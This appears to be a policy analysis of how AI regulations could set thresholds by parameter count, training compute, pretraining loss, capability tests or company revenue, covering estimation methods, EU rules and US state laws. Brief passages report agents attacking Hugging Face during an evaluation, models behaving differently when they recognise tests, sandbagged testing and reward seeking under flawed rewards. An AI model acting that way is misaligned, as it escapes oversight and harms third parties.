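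*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NightVision, an attempt to get around such restrictions. The method needs only the probability of each token the model produces and the model's response time. The probabilities give an estimate of the model's width. Response times for long prompts then give an estimate of its depth, because a deeper model takes longer to process the same text. The method calculates the parameter count from these two estimates, assuming a standard layer design.

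The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in depth and total size was about 53% when the researchers supplied the correct width. When they had to estimate the width too, the average error in size rose to about 65%. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%.

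NightVision is also expensive. Running it on a typical model took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. Almost all of those tokens go to estimating the width, since the timing measurements need only about 10 million. Response times also depend on the company's hardware and software, and Ellis and colleagues haven't tested the timing method on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them.

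Two other methods estimate size from what a model has memorized: Nikolić's uses famous texts and Li's uses obscure facts. To test them, each researcher repeatedly left out one open model, fitted the trend to the others and predicted the missing model's size. Nikolić's predictions for 19 dense models were all within a factor of two of the actual size. Li tested 93 models, including sparse ones and much smaller ones, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates based on a model's price and speed at a factor of two or more, so they are not a simple alternative.

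### When the error matters

These errors matter most when a model is near a threshold. If NightVision estimated a model at 10 billion parameters, the minimum in Vermont's H.341, and was off by its average of 53%, the true size could be as low as 6.5 billion or as high as 21 billion. Li's 90% interval would run from about 3 billion to 30 billion. NightVision would be little help near the one-billion figure in the EU recital, because it is least accurate for small models.

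Even a rough estimate can be enough to show that the largest closed models are over a parameter limit. The table shows some of Nikolić's unconfirmed results. The central estimate treats each model as dense, and the lower bound allows for error.

| Model | Lower bound | Central estimate | At least 10 billion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 405 billion | 638 billion | Yes |
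| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion | 21 billion | Probably |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 billion | 17 billion | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 billion | 4 billion | Unclear |

All six models probably have more than one billion parameters, so a regulator wouldn't need a precise count to apply a one-billion threshold to them. PauseAI's threshold of one trillion would be much harder to apply. Claude Opus 4.6 and the others could be on either side of it, because a lower bound can only show that a model is over the threshold.

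The lower bounds are not proof either. Nikolić sets each one at half the central estimate or at the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats at recalling famous texts, whichever is higher. When he compared dense models with one another, about one in ten findings that a model was larger were wrong. The bounds did hold for all 16 mixture-of-experts models he tested, but this was an easy test because the bounds were only 11% to 86% of the true total parameter counts. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

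A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to interfere with the estimates. Nikolić assumes developers aren't trying to hide a model's size. A company could make its model look smaller by training it to forget *Alice in Wonderland*, perhaps along with other famous books. Li's estimates have a similar weakness, since a cautious model may refuse to answer questions it could get right. Outside estimates could help a regulator decide which companies to question, but they would be weak grounds for a fine.

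### What developers must tell the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's documentation duties. Companies that sign the code commit to recording the information in its *Model Documentation Form*, which includes the total parameter count. Only the AI Office can obtain the exact figure. National authorities and downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, get one of eight ranges:

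- 1 to 500 million
- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- over 1 trillion

The ranges fit badly with the thresholds legislators have proposed. A model with 700 million parameters and one with 4 billion are in the same range, so a national authority couldn't tell from the form whether either had reached the recital's one billion. Vermont's 10 billion likewise falls inside the third range. Only PauseAI's trillion matches the edge of a range.

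Developers have to give the AI Office the exact figure only when it asks. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these commitments unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption makes little difference for the parameter count, because anyone can download the weights and check it.

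The code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed the transparency chapter must still meet the Act's documentation duties and show in some other way that they do.

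#### Checking the developer's answer

The AI Office can partly check a reported size against other entries in the form. For a dense model, dividing the training compute by six times the number of training tokens should give roughly the parameter count. The form's sample entries, which aren't meant to describe a single model, include 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens and 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters. The first two imply about 267 billion parameters, not 73 billion. A developer that reported these figures would need to explain the difference, but it might have a good reason, such as having trained on the same text three or four times.

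This check works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, because it gives the number of active parameters and the form has no entry for that. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute and data, the check would give about 37 billion active parameters. That is consistent with the true total of 671 billion, but also with a false claim of 100 billion. To catch the false claim, the AI Office would need to see the weights or find out how much memory the model uses.

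A regulator would also have to confirm that it was examining the right model. The form has an entry for evidence of authenticity. For a downloadable model, this can be a secure hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered the weights. For an online service, it can be just the web address, which doesn't show which weights are running there. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

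The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can demand documentation from providers, and each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements alone. If an evaluation includes access to the weights, officials would be able to count the parameters. If they can only send prompts to the model, they will have much the same difficulties as outside researchers.

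The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than thirty companies in late August 2026. The requests concerned safety, security and copyright, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Neither Boursorama nor Mondaq mentions questions about model size.

McKernon and colleagues would go further than the EU's system of requests. They propose that developers register a model's size before releasing it, with fines based on annual turnover for those that fail to comply. Other companies would have to check that a model was on the register before using it. This would help expose unregistered models, but a customer couldn't tell whether the registered size was correct.

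### Staying just under a limit

Developers can make up for a smaller parameter count with more training data, distillation or longer reasoning. How much this would help them avoid a rule depends on how far they need to shrink the model.

Suppose a law imposed duties on models with 10 billion or more parameters, and a developer was planning a dense 12-billion-parameter model trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 9.9 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 9.4 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model would take about 60% more compute, but running it would take less, which would make up the difference after about 50 trillion tokens of use. It would retain fewer obscure facts, but by Li's trend this would lower its score on his test by only about one percentage point.

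Training a smaller model on more text wouldn't be enough to match a much larger model while staying under the same limit. A 9.9-billion-parameter model would need about 2.5 quadrillion tokens to match the loss of a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion. That is roughly 70 times the 36 trillion in the Commission's worked example. These figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the formula, but the two cases differ enough for the comparison to be informative. The developer would also need better data, distillation or more computation per answer. A size limit would therefore probably produce a cluster of models just below it and have less effect on models well above it.

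A law's definition of size would influence how developers avoided its limit. If it counted total parameters, they could run the same layers several times. If it counted active parameters, they could add experts and use fewer of them for each token.

Avoiding the limit could also undermine the purpose of the rule. The 9.9-billion-parameter model would be about as capable as the one it replaced, but its developer would have no duties under the rule. It would also need less memory, so slightly more people could run it on their own computers. If the rule was meant to limit access to a dangerous capability, it would have slightly increased that access.

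None of the bills described earlier that would have used size as a trigger became law, so they provide no evidence of how developers respond to such a rule. The EU recital's figure isn't binding by itself, so developers have little reason to design a model around it.

### Commercial reasons to shrink

Even without a rule, developers have good reasons to make models smaller, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Nikolić cites a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models didn't apply until 2025.

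Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its main models and instead improved them through better algorithms, training data or reasoning. His evidence is that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same lower bound, 111 billion parameters. This match is partly an artefact of the method, because the bound is the size of a reference model that all three beat, and the next larger reference model has 124 billion parameters. The three models' central estimates range from 122 billion to 163 billion, and GPT-5.3 Chat, at 435 billion, doesn't fit the pattern.

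Other companies may be making their models larger. Nikolić's lower bound rose from 104 billion parameters for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 405 billion for the Gemini 3 Flash preview. He notes that a change in design, such as using more parameters per token, could also explain the rise.

A model just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that its developer was avoiding the rule. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B would fall below Vermont's threshold of 10 billion parameters, but at 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 18 gigabytes, a convenient size for a high-end consumer graphics card. To tell whether a rule changed model sizes, researchers would have to compare how many models fell just below and just above the limit before and after it took effect. They could do this for open models, but for closed ones they would need exact sizes, which only the AI Office can demand in the EU.

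## Do training compute, capability tests or company size make better thresholds?

Training compute is usually a better threshold than parameter count because it reflects the amount of training data as well as the model's size. But developers can now train very capable models with less compute than several laws assume. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but regulators can't get the results until the developer has built the model. A company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do, though lawmakers can use it to spare small companies from expensive duties.

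### From a billion parameters to 10²³ FLOP

The EU has in effect replaced a parameter figure with a compute figure. Recital 98 of the AI Act mentions a billion parameters and a "large" amount of training data, but gives no figure for the data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt.

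Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data, so the European Commission can set one threshold instead of two. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable one for now.

To choose the figure, the Commission looked at eight widely used but unnamed models with "approximately one billion parameters", a phrase it uses for anything from 600 million to 3.8 billion. It estimated training compute with the usual formula for six of the models. For the other two, it multiplied the hours of chip use by 50% of the chip's peak speed, which it assumed training achieved. The results in the table were recalculated from the Commission's inputs, so a few differ slightly from its rounded figures.

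| Model | Parameters | Training | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip hours | 1.1 × 10²³ | Barely |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
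| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 chip hours | 6.6 × 10²³ | Yes |

A threshold of one billion parameters would leave out only the smallest model, C, while the compute threshold leaves out only the largest, A. Model C took more compute to train than A because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text.

The compute threshold may get this pair wrong. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.10 for Model A and 2.27 for Model C, so Model A, which is below the threshold, should predict text better than Model C, which is above it. Model C has so few parameters that most of its extra training text hardly helps. The prediction could be wrong, because it extrapolates well beyond the experiments behind the formula and the two developers may have used data of different quality. In general, though, compute is a good proxy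 for capability when developers split it sensibly between model size and data, but it overrates small models that have trained for an extremely long time.

The estimate for Model H also looks too high. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model would need about 110 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the table. The chips may have run well below 50% of their peak speed, or the hours may include other work, such as running a teacher model for distillation. If Model H trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training used about 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

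The choice of examples also influenced the figure. An earlier list, used for the Commission's public consultation, included several models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission removed them because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, and it changed the proposed threshold. This was reasonable for a law about commercial products, but it means that 10²³ FLOP reflects how companies trained small models in 2025. The figure will become outdated as companies change how they train them, and the Commission says it may change its approach.

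The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions in both directions. For example, the Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the threshold.

### How to count the operations

A parameter count is exact once a rule has defined it, but training compute is usually an estimate. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is within 30% of the true figure. The provider of Model B could therefore honestly report 8.5 × 10²² FLOP and conclude that its model was under the threshold.

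Long passages can cause a much larger error, because the usual formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens within a passage. Kaplan and colleagues used the model's width to judge whether this work was negligible, but the Commission's footnote 13 appears to use the parameter count instead. Suppose a model has 600 million parameters and a width of 1,024. The omitted work would equal the counted work at about 12,000 tokens per passage by Kaplan's accounting, so the true compute would be twice the formula's estimate. The footnote would treat the formula as accurate until passages approached seven billion tokens. A provider that trained the model on 12,000-token passages could therefore follow the footnote in good faith and report half the real compute.

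The rules on distillation matter more for capable models. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. When the Commission assesses whether a model reaches that level, it counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discarded, but not the compute used to train the teacher model.

Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer uses the best trillion to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes about 5 × 10²². Together, that is about a fifth of the threshold, although the student might have acquired much of the teacher's skill. The presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply to the student, but the Commission could still designate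 it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

One reason to exclude the teacher's training compute is that developers often distil several students from one teacher, and counting that compute for each student would put even a tiny translation model over the threshold. But a compute threshold that excludes it can, much like a parameter count, miss a small model that gained its capability from a larger one.

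Training compute is also harder to verify than parameter count. An official who has a model's weights can use them to count the parameters but not to calculate the training compute, because two models with the same design take up the same space on a disk even if one was trained on ten times as much text. The official would need the developer's training records or the chip owner's logs.

### What 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP mean in practice

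Three American states have adopted a higher figure than the EU. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that triggered reporting under Biden's order. (Mondaq describes the EU's 10²⁵ as the threshold for general-purpose models, but it is the threshold for presumed systemic risk.)

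The table restates the three figures in more familiar terms. It assumes a dense model trained on 400 tokens per parameter, about the recent ratio for open models. It also assumes Nvidia H100 chips run at 35% of their 16-bit peak speed and cost two dollars an hour to rent. The costs cover only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments.

| Training compute | Legal use | Size of dense model | Chip hours | Rental cost |
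|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose models in the EU | 6.5 billion parameters | 80,000 | $160,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | 65 billion parameters | 8 million | $16 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier models in three US states | 200 billion parameters | 80 million | $160 million |

The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is within reach of a small company, while the American threshold requires a very large budget.

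As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026, and that analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A regulator with the staff to examine ten models a year would struggle with 200, many of which would be far behind the best.

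Lawmakers could set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest training run to date, which would keep the number of models covered steadier. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone else trains a bigger one. A relative threshold would also be hard to apply if companies kept their compute figures secret, because developers wouldn't know what the threshold was.

### Compute as a first filter

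Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what safety measures those models need.

Training compute works well as a regulatory threshold. A developer has to book chips and budget for a training run in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Hobbyists and most universities can't afford runs large enough to fall under the rule. Cloud companies also keep records of who rents their chips, which gives a regulator a second source of information.

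Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter, but missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and the next stage clears the model, whereas a dangerous model that it misses never reaches that stage. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low, provided that the first duties are light.

Critics point out that better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning can raise capability without raising the training compute that a law counts. The EU's rules do count compute used to train a model to reason, but that compute can add far more capability per operation than training on more text.

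A parameter count has all of these weaknesses and also leaves out the amount of training data, so these criticisms are not a reason to choose it over training compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, the argument that compute thresholds missed advanced models was mostly theoretical, because the leading companies kept their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, posted on X that outsiders had overestimated the company's compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up research on them.

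Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar statement the same day in an article on measuring capabilities. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. A figure for the first stage alone could have left out a lot of compute.

McCandlish and Kaplan didn't give a figure for any individual model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He infers that some of the Opus models used less. If he is right, the 10²⁶ threshold still identifies Anthropic's most powerful models. Nobody outside the company can check either claim, and the statement makes Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, look good. But McCandlish acknowledged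 that the disclosure had a competitive downside.

A threshold's effect depends on how each law uses it. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it must publish a transparency report before release only for models above that threshold. A highly capable Opus model below the threshold wouldn't need a report. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less willing developer could release a similar model without one.

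According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone had left a July 2026 incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The claim would be a strong argument against the threshold if OpenAI confirmed the compute figures, but McCandlish conceded that Anthropic doesn't know how other developers train their models.

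#### Would a lower figure work?

Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. Mowshowitz calls the obligations in Anthropic's June proposals "not ambitious" in his weekly newsletter (*AI #173*).

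Lowering the threshold is sensible if compute is only a filter, but it is hard to tell how much it would help without knowing how much compute the models used. Kaplan writes that many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP. That could mean 5 × 10²⁵, which the new threshold would cover, or 8 × 10²⁴, which it would miss.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 let developers reach a given level of capability with about a third of the compute. If efficiency improved threefold every year, a capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would require 10²⁵ after a little over two years. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold while falling costs brought more ordinary models above it.

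The same trend would make secret training easier. Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring every computing centre large enough to train a dangerous model. Under the assumptions in the table above, a 100-day training run would need about 33,000 H100 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 3,300 to reach 10²⁵, and the smaller number would be much easier to hide. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements. Nesov is less worried, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need the larger amount of compute.

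### Measuring loss directly

Compute and parameters both predict loss only indirectly, so a regulator could try to measure the loss itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something like this in November 2026. In an excerpt quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and use it in shared safety standards. Companies could agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

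Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first phase of its training. Unlike compute, it captures gains from better algorithms and data. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which the models hadn't trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A regulator who watched only compute would miss whatever part of this improvement came from better algorithms or data.

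In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but doubts it would work as a limit, because it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. His comparison of OpenAI's models supports this well. The figures are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and the capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

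| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models also had nearly identical pretraining losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

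Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which flawed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. A parameter limit could have the same effect.

A regulator would also struggle to compare loss between companies. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a model trained on more code would have a lower loss on that text without being more capable in general. Companies would need to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

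### Thresholds based on capability

The most direct solution is to regulate models based on what they can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which creates a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", is a step in this direction. Mondaq notes that it sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency determine which models are covered. The director can therefore respond to evidence about a model's abilities even if the model took relatively little compute to train.

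This flexibility means that developers can't predict an official's judgement the way they can calculate their own compute. The scheme is voluntary, so the uncertainty does little harm, but under a law with fines, companies would want the test, the score and the procedure in writing.

Capability thresholds are difficult to write down. The European Commission concluded that it wasn't feasible to list precise capabilities for a general-purpose model, because such models have too many uses. It may use benchmarks in future, and says it will keep looking for criteria that small companies can apply easily. A list of dangerous capabilities would be shorter than a list of everything a general model can do, so a capability threshold is more realistic for identifying risky models than for identifying general-purpose ones.

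#### Tests come late

A developer can't test a model's capabilities before training it. By the time the developer has the results, it has already spent the money on training and has a strong reason to release the model. Someone could also have stolen the weights by then, and the company's own staff may already be using the model. Testing can itself be dangerous. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

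Testing at intervals during training would shorten the delay. A developer could test the model after each tenth of the planned compute and stop training if a dangerous ability appeared. But reinforcement learning near the end can add a great deal of capability, so passing an early test wouldn't guarantee that the finished model was safe. Kaplan suggests a different safeguard, a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor.

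#### Tests can understate what a model can do

A capability test's result also depends on how hard the tester tries, as the looped models showed. A developer that wanted a low score could limit the model's reasoning or leave out useful tools. A parameter count doesn't have this problem, because the developer can't lower it by measuring carelessly.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan points out that the models' growing awareness of evaluations makes the improvement hard to interpret.

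Independent testers could catch careless or biased testing, though there may not be enough of them yet. The Commission plans to consider that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Illinois has gone further than other states by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit.

California may follow. In November 2026, a state agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends mandatory safety standards and licensed organisations to check that models meet them. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organisations would turn the standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order an immediate halt if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.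 The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

Thorough capability testing takes experts, time and a lot of inference compute, so nobody could do it for every model that appears online. A rule based on capability tests will therefore usually need an easy way to select which models to test, and regulators would still have to choose between training compute and parameter count for that step.

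### Thresholds based on company size

California uses revenue to decide which frontier developers get the heaviest duties. These "large frontier developers" are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also has a $500 million revenue condition.

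All frontier developers in California must publish transparency reports, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

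The $500 million revenue threshold came out of political bargaining. A committee of the California State Assembly first added a revenue condition of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. A later Assembly analysis reports that legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Neither analysis ties the revenue figure to evidence about which companies build dangerous models.

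Revenue has advantages as a threshold. Companies already calculate it for their accounts and tax returns, and auditors check it. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large group from avoiding the threshold by placing its model in a small subsidiary. Revenue also indicates whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff.

A revenue threshold can miss a developer that builds a powerful model before it sells anything. A start-up that had raised $1 billion from investors could afford the $160 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With no revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that gave its model's weights away could stay below the revenue threshold for years, even though nobody could recall the model after release.

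The revenue condition also lags behind a developer's growth. A developer whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Such models could pose that risk sooner as training becomes more efficient.

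A revenue threshold works only alongside a condition about the model, because by itself it would cover supermarkets and oil companies. Legislatures can use compute or parameters to help decide which models need attention, and revenue to help decide how much they can reasonably ask of the companies behind those models.

### How the measures compare

| | Parameter count | Training compute | Capability tests | Company revenue |
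|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Before training | Roughly before training, more precisely afterwards | During or after training | Before training, from last year's accounts |
| Cost of measuring | Almost nothing | Low | High | Almost nothing |
| How a regulator can check it | Exactly, with the weights | From training records and chip logs | By repeating the tests, with access to the model | From audited accounts |
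| How a developer can stay under | Train a smaller model for longer, distil, or repeat layers | Improve algorithms, distil, or use more inference compute | Test badly, or build a model that hides its abilities | Postpone sales or give the model away |
| Closeness to risk | Weak | Moderate, but weakening | Closest, though harm also depends on use | Very weak |

The measures available earliest tend to be the least directly related to risk. Compute is the best compromise for a duty that has to begin before training, such as notifying a regulator. If test results exist, there is no good reason to use compute or parameter count to decide whether a developer may release a model.

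Who a law covers also depends on how it combines its conditions. California's heaviest duties require both high compute and high revenue, so a developer that falls short on either is exempt from them. This exempts a well-funded start-up with no sales, and also a rich company whose models each took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This lets it act when a capable model needed surprisingly little compute, provided officials notice the model in time.
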